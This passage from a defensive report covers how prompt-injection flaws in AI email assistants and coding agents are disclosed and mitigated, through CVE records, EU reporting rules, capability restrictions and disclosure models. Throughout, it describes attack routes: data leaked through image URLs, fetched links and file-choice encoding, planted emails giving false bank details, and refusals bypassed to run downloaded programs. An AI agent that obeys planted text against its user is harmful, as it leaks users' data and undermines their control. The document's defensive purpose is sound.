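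If no upgrade removes a weakness, an accurate record would list every version as affected and none as fixed. The rules permit this because they recommend but don't require naming a fixed version. But the administrator's scanner would then raise the same alert every week, whichever version she installed. She would probably mute it, and might then miss a later change to the record, such as a new protective setting.

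The version is also a poor guide to who is at risk. Two companies may run the same version of an email assistant, but only the one with automatic sending switched on can lose data through emails the assistant sends. A CVE record has optional fields for vulnerable configurations and workarounds, but they contain ordinary prose, which a scanner can't compare with a company's settings.

The CVE Program requires the tag "unsupported-when-assigned" on records that cover only products that no longer receive fixes. An administrator who sees the tag knows to replace the product instead of waiting for an update. The program's rules describe no equivalent tag for a supported product with a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

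Administrators may also get less help from the US National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records and has traditionally added its own details. SecurityWeek reports that the database now schedules this work only for records that meet its priority criteria. It still lists the others, and users can request details by email, but many records will contain little beyond what the organisation that assigned the CVE wrote. For an open prompt injection, that organisation therefore needs to describe the risky configuration properly in its original record.

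### Similar tools, with and without a warning

When Guan published Comment and Control in April 2026, the three vendors had issued no CVE numbers or advisories for it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) applied then. The current edition's revision history lists no change to the provisions on flaws without fixes, AI products or flaws that require someone else to act. Maintainers could have reduced the danger by changing their own settings, so there was already a strong case for issuing a number and an advisory.

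In June, two flaws in closely related products did get CVE numbers. One was in Claude Code, which normally asks the developer before it fetches a web page. Anthropic had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), an attacker who got text into Claude Code's prompt could make it fetch files from the attacker's pages on that site. Hugging Face counts downloads, so the attacker could have Claude Code encode stolen data in its choice of files, then read the data from the counters. ZombieAgent also encoded stolen data in the choice of what to fetch.

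The other flaw was in Google's Gemini CLI and the GitHub action that runs it, the tool Guan had hijacked with a comment. According to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a malicious settings file could run commands on the host machine before the sandbox started. The attack apparently didn't require the model to follow a planted instruction.

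| | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Gemini CLI and its GitHub action |
| CVE record published | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Affected versions | From 0.2.54, before 2.1.163 | Gemini CLI before 0.39.1; the action before 0.1.22 |
| Severity, out of 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Main type of weakness | A list of approved inputs that allows too much | Poor checking of input |

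In both cases, the vendor could name the version that fixed the flaw. This probably explains the numbers better than severity does, since Anthropic had scored Guan's attack at 9.4, well above the Claude Code flaw. Guan said in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google had responded by adding protective instructions to Gemini's system prompt and had left its tools unchanged. A version with those instructions may resist the attack more often, but Google could hardly list it as fixed.

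Neither record lists CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, even though the Claude Code attack depends on injected text. An administrator who searched that category would miss both.

The CVE records also appeared later than the vendors' advisories. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the Claude Code advisory to 17 June, six days before its CVE record. Google's advisory, copied in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), appeared on 24 April, 61 days before its CVE record. A company whose scanner checked only for CVE numbers would have waited two months for a warning about the Gemini CLI flaw, which had the highest possible severity.

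### What a documentation edit leaves out

After Guan's report, Anthropic added a warning to the documentation, which maintainers who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread. The warning was even less useful to anyone running an older version.

Developers often *pin* a tool, meaning they name an exact version in the project's configuration and use it until somebody changes that setting. Pinning is good practice because it stops a faulty or hijacked update from reaching the project automatically. But a maintainer who pinned Anthropic's review tool in September 2025 would still have been running the old code in November, after Anthropic had blocked the *ps* command. She would not have had the block or been told about it.

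Even if she found the new advice, she might not be able to tell whether her version had the protection or the recommended setting, because a documentation page usually describes the latest version. She would also have no indication that the advice was new or followed a critical report. Most importantly, nothing would prompt her to ask whether someone had already stolen the project's keys and whether she should replace them.

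Google handled pinning better in its Gemini CLI advisory, part of which is reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*. The action fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, and Google advised anyone who had specified a version to upgrade and to check the settings of the workflows that use it. Checking the settings matters for prompt injection because a maintainer can install the newest version and still give the agent far too many permissions.

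Advisories can also fail to reach users. GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, warns a project about a vulnerable action if the project specifies a version number, but not if it pins the action to an exact commit, which is the strictest and safest form of pinning. Maintainers who pin to a commit may therefore have to look for warnings themselves.

### A legal duty to warn

In the European Union, some vendors must by law warn users about flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules in Article 14 apply from 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. Once a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must meet three reporting deadlines.

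| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the flaw and the attack, measures taken so far, and measures users can take |
| 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | A final report |

These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability, and all users where appropriate. Where necessary, it must explain how they can limit the harm. If it doesn't inform them in time, the response team may do so.

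Even without a patch, the manufacturer must send the early warning and the 72-hour notification, and inform users. A mitigating measure is enough to start the 14-day period for the final report, so blocking outside images would start it even if the model remained vulnerable. If the manufacturer had no measure to offer, the final report would have no due date, though the response team can ask for an interim report. These rules are better for users of an AI agent than the usual advisory process, in which the vendor often writes to them only once it has something for them to install.

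The Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network, including server functions that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs to work. Claude Code seems clearly covered, because developers install it on their own machines. An assistant's phone or desktop app would probably be covered too, along with the servers behind it. A service that people use only through a web browser may not be, because the Act does not automatically treat online services as products. The same assistant could therefore be covered for someone who uses the app but not for someone who uses the website, even when the same flaw affects both. The Act also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

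The duty to report a vulnerability applies only if it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own account doesn't meet this definition. The American agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws when their CVE records appeared, so on that evidence neither would have triggered the duty even if it had been in force. Prompt injection can also leave few traces, as with the Copilot attacks that Varonis found, and a vendor that doesn't look for evidence of attacks may never learn of any.

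It is also unclear what counts as the vulnerability, because the Act doesn't mention prompt injection. If it is the model's general tendency to follow planted text, a vendor could argue that one report covers every future attack. If it is the route an attacker used to steal the data, each new route needs its own report and its own notice to users. Separate reports would be more useful, because users can close a route but can't change the model's tendency.

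Another part of the Act may eventually matter more for weaknesses that stay open. From December 2027, the information supplied with a product must include known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This duty applies even if no attack has taken place, so a vendor whose assistant reads emails from strangers would presumably have to explain the danger.

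### Which capability to remove

A warning should help its reader decide what to switch off. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one stops an injection from stealing the data. The office worker's agent has all three, because it searches her mailbox, reads strangers' emails and can send mail.

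In October 2025, Meta published a similar rule for developers, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should have human supervision, such as approval of its actions, or another reliable check.

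The main difference is that Meta's third property also includes changing things. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete a customer's records by following instructions in an email. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover this case, since nothing leaves the company, but under Meta's rule the agent would need supervision. Some combinations that both rules allow are still unsafe. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can post in public has only two of Meta's properties, yet an attacker could still use it to publish spam or insults under its owner's name.

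| What to remove | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text | Most indirect injections, unless an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account | Help with customers' emails, public web pages and outside code |
| Private data | Theft of that data | Answers based on the user's own mail, files or calendar |
| Every way of sending data out | Theft by the agent, if no route is left | Web research, links and automatic replies |
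| The power to change things | Deleted files, unwanted purchases and altered settings | The user has to file, book or edit by hand |

Willison doubts that people can realistically keep untrusted text away from AI tools, given how they like to use those tools. He is probably right about email assistants, because much of their work is handling emails from strangers. Removing one of the other capabilities is usually more practical, and which one to remove depends on who receives the warning.

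#### A consumer

The simplest step for someone using an assistant at home is to disconnect the services it doesn't need. If she mostly asks it to research holidays, it doesn't need access to her mailbox. Without that access, an injection on a hotel's web page could still make the assistant give her bad advice or leak what she types into the conversation, but it couldn't reach her email. She would have to find her old booking confirmations herself.

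If she does want help with her email, she could instead switch off the assistant's web access and require her approval before it sends anything. Not every product offers separate switches, so she may have to decide whether to connect the mailbox at all. After a warning about planted memories, she should also look through what the assistant has stored about her and delete anything she doesn't recognise. This takes a few minutes, though she may lose some preferences she wanted to keep.

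An ordinary user of an email assistant can't check its logs or change how it builds its prompts, so an advisory that recommends either is useless to her. Telling her to "be careful with suspicious emails" helps little, because the assistant may read the email before she does.

#### An administrator

The office worker's employer has more choices. An administrator may be able to keep outside emails out of the assistant's searches, limit which folders it can read, or stop it from sending mail outside the company. Each setting can protect hundreds of people who never saw the advisory, but it can also inconvenience them, and staff who lose a useful assistant may start pasting company email into a personal AI assistant.

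She can choose different settings for different teams. The sales team needs help with customers' emails but may not need the assistant to search the company's contracts. The legal team may need the contracts but could manage without summaries of outside mail. Splitting access this way follows the Rule of Two and takes away less than removing a feature for the whole company, but it takes work to set up, and someone has to update it when people change jobs.

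The administrator can also look for attacks. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input, output and tool use. Attackers will probably need several tries before an injection works, so failed attempts to use a tool may be an early sign of an attack. However, the logs would be another store of private emails for the company to protect. Logging also doesn't stop the first successful attack, so it works better alongside a restriction than in place of one.

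#### A developer running a coding agent

A developer often controls all the agent's capabilities directly. She can keep the project's keys off the machine where the agent reads strangers' text, or give the agent a key that permits only the current job and expires soon afterwards. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need a key that can publish software. These restrictions make the setup more complicated, and some jobs will fail until she works out which permissions they need.

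She can also restrict network access to a list of approved sites, but the entries have to be narrow. The Claude Code flaw arose because Anthropic had approved a whole site where strangers could publish. Willison describes two similar cases from Rehberger's August 2025 series. OpenAI's ChatGPT could display images from any address ending in *windows.net*, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and log who opens a file. A suggested list of approved sites for OpenAI's coding agent Codex included *azure.net*, under which anyone can rent a server. A developer should check who can publish at an approved address, not only who owns it.

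Blocking outgoing requests may not be enough either. Rehberger found that Devin had a tool for opening a port, which lets other computers connect to the agent's machine. An injection could make Devin open a port, and the attacker could then connect and collect the data. If the developer removes that tool, she loses an easy way to show colleagues a website she is building. Running the agent on a disposable machine with no keys and no network is much safer for work on strangers' code, but the agent can't download missing components there, so she may have to install them in advance.

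### An email assistant without outside links

Suppose the office worker's employer responds to an advisory by changing one setting. The setting stops her assistant from opening web addresses outside the company and stops the application from loading outside images in the assistant's answers. Ordinary code enforces both restrictions. The assistant can still read strangers' emails, search her mailbox, show links in its answers and send email.

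| Attack | After the change |
|---|---|
| An image address in the answer carries stolen data, as in EchoLeak | Ends |
| The assistant opens an address that contains stolen data, as in ShadowLeak | Ends |
| The assistant spells out data by the order in which it opens addresses, as in ZombieAgent | Ends |
| The assistant fetches further commands from the attacker's server, as in Reprompt | Ends |
| The answer contains a link with stolen data, and the user clicks it | Remains, because her browser opens the link |
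| The assistant emails the data to the attacker | Remains |
| The assistant deletes or moves her emails | Remains, if it has permission to do so |
| A planted email makes the assistant give false bank details | Remains |

The four attacks that the setting stops all depend on the assistant or the application contacting an outside server by itself. The setting stops them however the attacker words the email, unless an approved internal address passes requests on to other sites, as the Teams address did in EchoLeak.

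The worker loses a useful function because the assistant can no longer open links. When a supplier sends a link to an invoice, the assistant can't read the page and tell her the amount. It also can't check a delivery or summarise an article from a newsletter. She can open the page herself and paste the text into the assistant. The text might contain an injection, but the assistant still couldn't use a web address to send her data out.

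Her employer could reasonably approve the supplier's website as an exception if no one but the supplier can publish there or see which pages visitors open. Approving a general file-sharing site would be a mistake, because an attacker could also be a customer of that site.

Sending mail is the most serious remaining route for theft. The employer could require the worker's approval for each message to an outside address, which would add a click to every reply. The application should show her the recipient and the full text so she can check what she is approving. Approval would not prevent false bank details, so staff should also confirm any change of payment details by phone, using a number they already have.

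The administrator can test the setting without writing an attack. She asks the assistant directly to open a page on a server she controls, then checks whether the server received a request. This is a better test of whether the code blocks the request than planting the instruction in an email, because the model is more likely to follow a direct request from the user. A planted instruction might fail only because the model ignored it that time. She should repeat the test with an outside image, because a different part of the application may load images.

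### A model advisory for a weakness that stays open

The advisory below is for an invented product, Example Mail Assistant. It leaves out attack wording because an administrator can follow the advice without it. It has a date and explicitly covers older versions, so that someone on a pinned version knows what to do.

> **Example Mail Assistant may follow instructions in emails from outside senders.** We published this notice on 1 December 2026 and will next review it on 1 March 2027. The weakness is still open. No version removes it, and we have no date for one that will. It affects all versions if the assistant can read email from outside your organisation. The risk of data theft is highest if the assistant can also search other mail and either open outside links or send messages without approval. An attacker sends an email to one of your users, and the assistant reads it while answering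 a request. The user does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack does not work every time, but an attacker can send more than one email. In version 4.2 or later, turn off "Open outside links and images" and turn on "Ask before sending outside the organisation". Both changes apply to all users. The assistant will no longer summarise linked web pages, and users will have to approve each outside message. Earlier versions lack these settings, so turn off access to outside email until you can upgrade. Upgrading alone does not change your existing settings. After these changes, an email can still make the assistant give false answers, show a harmful link, or move and delete messages. Users should not click links in its answers that they did not ask for, and should confirm changes to payment details by phone. If you cannot accept these risks, turn off access to outside email.

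## What alternatives to a fixed embargo have been proposed?

Under a fixed embargo, the vendor gets the full report immediately and everyone else waits until the embargo ends. The alternatives release some of the information to the public sooner or send the report to more people. Researchers and vendors already use four of the five arrangements described here, although early notices have so far covered only ordinary software. The fifth, reporting systems designed for AI flaws, has so far produced a conference pilot and a demonstration website.

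### Early notice without details

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which its researchers still report each bug privately but announce within about a week that they have done so. They publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the date the deadline expires, but withhold technical details, attack code and anything else that would help someone find the bug.

Willis intended the notices mainly for companies that build other companies' components into their own products. A phone maker that sees a notice about a chip driver can ask the chip company and prepare to ship the fix. The deployer of an AI agent is in a similar position, but the notice would give it little to act on. A typical entry in the trial reads "Apple, Image Codecs". The equivalent for EchoLeak would have been "Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot", from which no administrator could have worked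 out that outside email was the danger.

Attackers would also learn little from the notice. Project Zero argues that all complex software has bugs, so knowing that someone has found one in Android's media server doesn't help anybody find it. In an online discussion of the trial, the commenter woodruffw objected that a small open-source project may make only a handful of security-related changes in 90 days. An attacker who has seen the notice can watch for the fix and use it to work out the bug before users install the fix. This is a real danger for open-source coding agents, but it doesn't arise if nobody is going to fix the flaw.

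The drawback for the vendor is bad publicity about a problem that customers can't yet assess. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but feared that notices with no indication of severity would cause needless panic. Willis had argued that people no longer find the mere existence of bugs alarming. He may be right, but then the notices also won't prompt customers to take precautions such as disconnecting a mailbox.

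Schneier also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. The record so far is mixed. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports still within their deadlines, 33 of which concerned Apple. But five of the six reports that had passed their deadlines without a fix concerned Google's own Android system or Pixel phones.

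The trial is a poor test of early notice for prompt injection because neither year's list names an AI assistant or agent, and vendors usually fix the listed bugs. According to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, only one of the reports from 2025 was still open past its deadline by March 2026.

### Split publication

In split publication, the researcher gives the vendor the full report and immediately tells the public which design is risky and which settings reduce the risk. The researcher publishes the working attack text only after the vendor has closed the attack route, or withholds it permanently. Researchers at Radboud University did much the same with the MIFARE Classic chip.

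Rehberger did it for an AI agent in November 2025. Google had just released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, based partly on code licensed from another editor, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf that May and found them again in Google's product. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he described five weaknesses about a week after the release:

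- By default, the model decided for itself whether a command was safe to run without asking the developer.
- The agent followed instructions written in invisible characters.
- It could use connected outside services, such as a system for tracking bug reports, without approval.
- It could send a file's contents to an attacker by opening a web address.
- It could leak data in the same way by loading an image.

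He left out the attack text "for now" and said that, as precautions, developers could turn off automatic execution, approve commands by hand and disable dangerous tools. He also suggested that they consider other editors until Google had dealt with the problems. He kept other flaws private until Google had fixed them, declined to fix them or missed a deadline.

Withholding the text hindered attackers more for some of these weaknesses than for others. The models often refused to download and run a program from the internet, and Rehberger needed several tricks to get past these refusals. An attacker who read his post would have had to find other tricks. The image leak required no such search, because researchers had been publishing attacks of that kind for years.

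Developers benefited because they could change their settings the same day. Google, which had launched a product a week earlier, lost the quiet period that an embargo would have given it, and a well-known researcher recommended its competitors.

One objection is that people may not believe in an attack they can't try. Rehberger answered this with videos of his attacks, which are convincing and harder to copy than text. Another objection is that defenders need examples. Project Zero publishes attack code partly so that security staff can test their defences and recognise real attacks. However, a deployer can test many settings by planting a harmless instruction, or ask the researcher for the real one in confidence.

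Project Zero's main defence of publishing attack code also applies poorly to prompt injection. The team says that its code usually needs a lot of further work before a criminal can use it, and that attackers who use published bugs prefer those that need little extra work, such as design flaws. A finished injection needs almost none, since the attacker only has to change the address the data is sent to.

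Withholding the text of a prompt injection doesn't delay attacks for long, because other people can write their own. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) presented a complete attack on Antigravity that still leaked a key through an image. Because Rehberger hadn't kept his whole report secret, developers had by then had almost seven months to act on his advice.

### The pattern without the product's name

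A researcher can also publish the attack without naming the company whose product is vulnerable. The security company Rein Security did this with a major retailer's shopping assistant (SecurityInfoWatch, *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*). Rein reported the flaws on 13 March 2026, a day after finding them. The retailer had still not fixed them when Rein published on 16 July, 125 days after reporting them. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

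The assistant could compare products using information from other websites, so an attacker could plant instructions on one of those sites. The retailer had a filter meant to keep conversations to shopping, but it was weaker in the search box than in the chat window. Through the search box, the researchers got the assistant to reveal parts of its prompt and a description of its tools. They say they then ran their own code on the system behind it. They also found Google Maps keys in the app's network traffic.

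Other companies can learn from this without knowing the retailer's name. A developer with a similar assistant can check whether every text box goes through the same filter. Rein also argues that filters on a model's input and output can't detect which tools the agent uses in between, which is a risk for anyone who relies on such filters alone.

The warning barely helped the retailer's own customers, because they couldn't tell it was about them. An attacker might well identify the retailer by trying the apps of a few dozen large ones, since Rein mentions a mobile app, a product comparison feature and a list of "Sources" under the answers. Leaving out the name may therefore protect the retailer's reputation better than it protects shoppers. It also puts little pressure on the retailer to fix the problems, some of which, such as the unfiltered search box, look repairable.

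Outsiders also can't check a claim about an unnamed product, and the retailer can't dispute it without identifying itself. In Rein's defence, a researcher facing a legal threat may have to report anonymously or not at all. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could make anonymous reports more credible by checking the evidence privately and confirming that the product exists. Anonymity is also easier to justify when many products share the weakness, because the warning then reaches the right people whichever product the researcher tested.

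### A list of known weaknesses

In the arrangements described so far, the researcher decides what to publish. A vendor can instead keep a public list of known, unresolved weaknesses and add each one when it confirms a report. The general problem then needs no agreed embargo, though a researcher may still keep the attack text private.

Google started a list of known issues for Antigravity within about a week of the product's release, after researchers began sending in reports. Willison (2025) noted that the list included both data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Google said it was working to fix these issues, and it would not pay bounties for them.

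A developer who read the list could learn of the danger months before a normal embargo would have ended. Attackers gained little, since the entries describe already familiar types of attack. Google had to admit publicly that a new product was unsafe in certain ways, but it also saved its staff from judging the same report many times.

That saving is also the main reason to distrust such a list. A vendor can add a weakness, reject every later report of it and never fix it. Researchers who can't earn anything from a listed weakness may stop studying it, and in that case nobody outside the company would notice if it got worse. The Antigravity leak that Odson and Morris published in June 2026 was of a kind Google had listed in November 2025.

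Google did continue to fix flaws in Antigravity, however. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) describes a flaw in the editor's file-search tool that let a prompt injection run commands outside the sandbox. Google patched it after a researcher reported it. The tool had not checked its input properly, so engineers had specific code to correct.

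The list can also make clear which reports a vendor still wants. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, March 2026) quotes a line from Google's list that asks for a report if an attack works while automatic execution is off. Under this rule, attacks on developers who leave the risky default on are a known problem, but Google is prepared to defend the protection developers get by turning it off. This helps researchers, and developers even more, because it identifies the setting that matters.

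Developers are unlikely to see the list, because Google keeps it in the "invalid reports" section of its bug bounty site, mainly so that researchers know what not to send. The entries would be more useful inside Antigravity, next to the setting for automatic execution. Each should also have a next review date, as in the model advisory in the last section, so that readers can tell whether Google is still working on the issue.

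### Reporting systems built for AI

Two proposals would change the reporting process itself. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose that independent people settle disputes over what counts as a flaw. Longpre and co-authors propose that one report reach everyone who may need it.

#### A published standard and a right of appeal

Cattell and colleagues build on model cards, documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it performs. They propose that a vendor publish a fuller card for its whole product, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the vendor states what the product should do. Under "scope", it lists known problems, including those it can't fix and those that may take years to fix. A flaw is then any unexpected behaviour that falls outside the stated intent and scope.

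The process has four stages:

1. The researcher submits the inputs used and the outputs that the product should not have produced. One example can be enough.
2. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour conflicts with the card. It can reject the report on either ground, or because the examples are not representative.
3. The researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the vendor.
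4. If the report succeeds, the examples go into an automatic test that runs again on later versions, because a problem solved in one version can return in the next.

Under this process, FireTail could have appealed when Google refused its Gemini report. The panel can also decide that a problem outside the card's scope still deserves public disclosure because of its potential impact. None of the four bounty programmes described earlier has an obvious equivalent.

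The card would give the office worker a public warning if her assistant's vendor had listed prompt injection among the problems it can't fix. But the vendor could then refuse reports about it. Cattell and colleagues give "prompt injections are out of scope" as an example of what a card might say about a model with no protections. A vendor could therefore avoid most reports by listing enough exclusions.

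One proposal is a rule on "common use". If enough customers use a product in a way the vendor hadn't planned for, that use comes into scope and people can report flaws in it. The proposal doesn't specify how many customers are enough. An assistant connected to millions of mailboxes would presumably meet any reasonable threshold, so its vendor could hardly claim that reading emails from strangers was an unforeseen use.

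A card would show attackers which weaknesses the vendor expects to leave open, much as Google's list would. The vendor would have to write the card, keep it up to date and accept that outsiders may overrule it. A vendor can decline to do this, because the process depends on vendors taking part.

The organisers of a hacking event at the DEF CON 32 conference in 2024 tested the main parts of this process. Participants received model cards and submitted reports through a special platform, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that the event showed the process is feasible. Ghosh is an author of both papers. The event is weaker evidence of how a company would behave if a panel told it to accept an expensive and embarrassing report about a product already on sale.

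#### One report to many recipients

A researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' products now has to contact each company separately, as Guan did with three makers of coding agents. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination centre that would tag each report and forward it to subscribers. Meta could then receive everything tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency everything tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

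Longpre and co-authors argued in 2025 for a broad definition of the flaws people should be able to report. They have since built FLARE-AI, a reporting system based on this principle, which was presented in 2026. To prepare it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and they found little sign that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

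In FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The researcher can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. The system suggests recipients based on the products in the report and sends the report in a format their software can read.

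This would have let Guan notify many more companies with one form, and each could have checked its own agent for the same weakness. But the system mainly reaches developers and coordinators, not the deployers and users who control many of the settings. It also can't do much about the 96 AI companies for which Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel.

Project Zero doesn't share its reports early, partly because more recipients mean more chances of a leak. A leak of a general pattern matters less than a leak of a working attack, so a researcher could send the pattern to everyone and the attack text only to the companies whose products it works on. Longpre and colleagues also don't store reports on their own server by default, to avoid creating a central target for thieves.

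Under FLARE-AI, vendors would have to process more reports, including some about attacks that don't affect them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports, and a demonstration is online. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing answer options. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, better triage or faster action. FLARE-AI also does not specify how long recipients should keep a report secret, so it would need to be combined with one of the other arrangements.

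### A booking agent under all five arrangements

Suppose a travel company sells an agent that finds and books hotels. The agent has to read hotels' web pages, which strangers write, and it uses the traveller's stored passwords to make bookings. A researcher shows that a planted page can make the agent send one of those passwords to an attacker. The company replies that the agent needs both abilities and that the company doesn't plan to fix the problem.

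| Arrangement | Who learns what, and when | What the traveller can do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Within a week, the public learns that the agent has a reported flaw. Under Project Zero's rules, the details follow once the company refuses a repair. | Almost nothing until the details appear | Little at first, then the whole attack |
| Split publication | The public learns at once that web pages can make the agent leak passwords. Only the company has the attack text. | Remove stored passwords and book by hand | A route to aim at, but no working text |
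| Pattern without the name | After some months, the public learns that an unnamed booking agent leaks passwords. | Take precautions if she suspects it is hers | An attack to try on every booking agent |
| Vendor's list | The public learns of the weakness when the company adds it. | The same as under split publication, if she finds the list | A known type of weakness in a named product |
| AI flaw reporting | The company, other agent makers and coordinators get the report at once. The company's card may list the weakness. | Nothing, unless she reads the card or a recipient warns her | Nothing from the report unless it leaks, and a little from the card |

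Early notice works badly here because it was designed for a vendor that is working on a repair. This company's refusal would lead to publication of the full attack within days, possibly before travellers had heard of any precaution. Publishing the attack pattern without naming the company would mainly help its competitors, who could check their own agents.

Split publication helps the traveller most, and unlike a vendor's list or a model card, it doesn't require the company's cooperation. The researcher could still send the report to other agent makers on the same day through a system like FLARE-AI.

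The traveller would have to give up part of what she bought. She could keep using the agent to search for hotels but log in and book the room herself. If she wanted it to keep booking, she could follow Willison's advice for coding agents and give it only credentials with a strict spending limit. A prepaid card and a separate hotel account with no other personal details would serve the same purpose. The attack could still steal the account password, but the thief would find little there to take.
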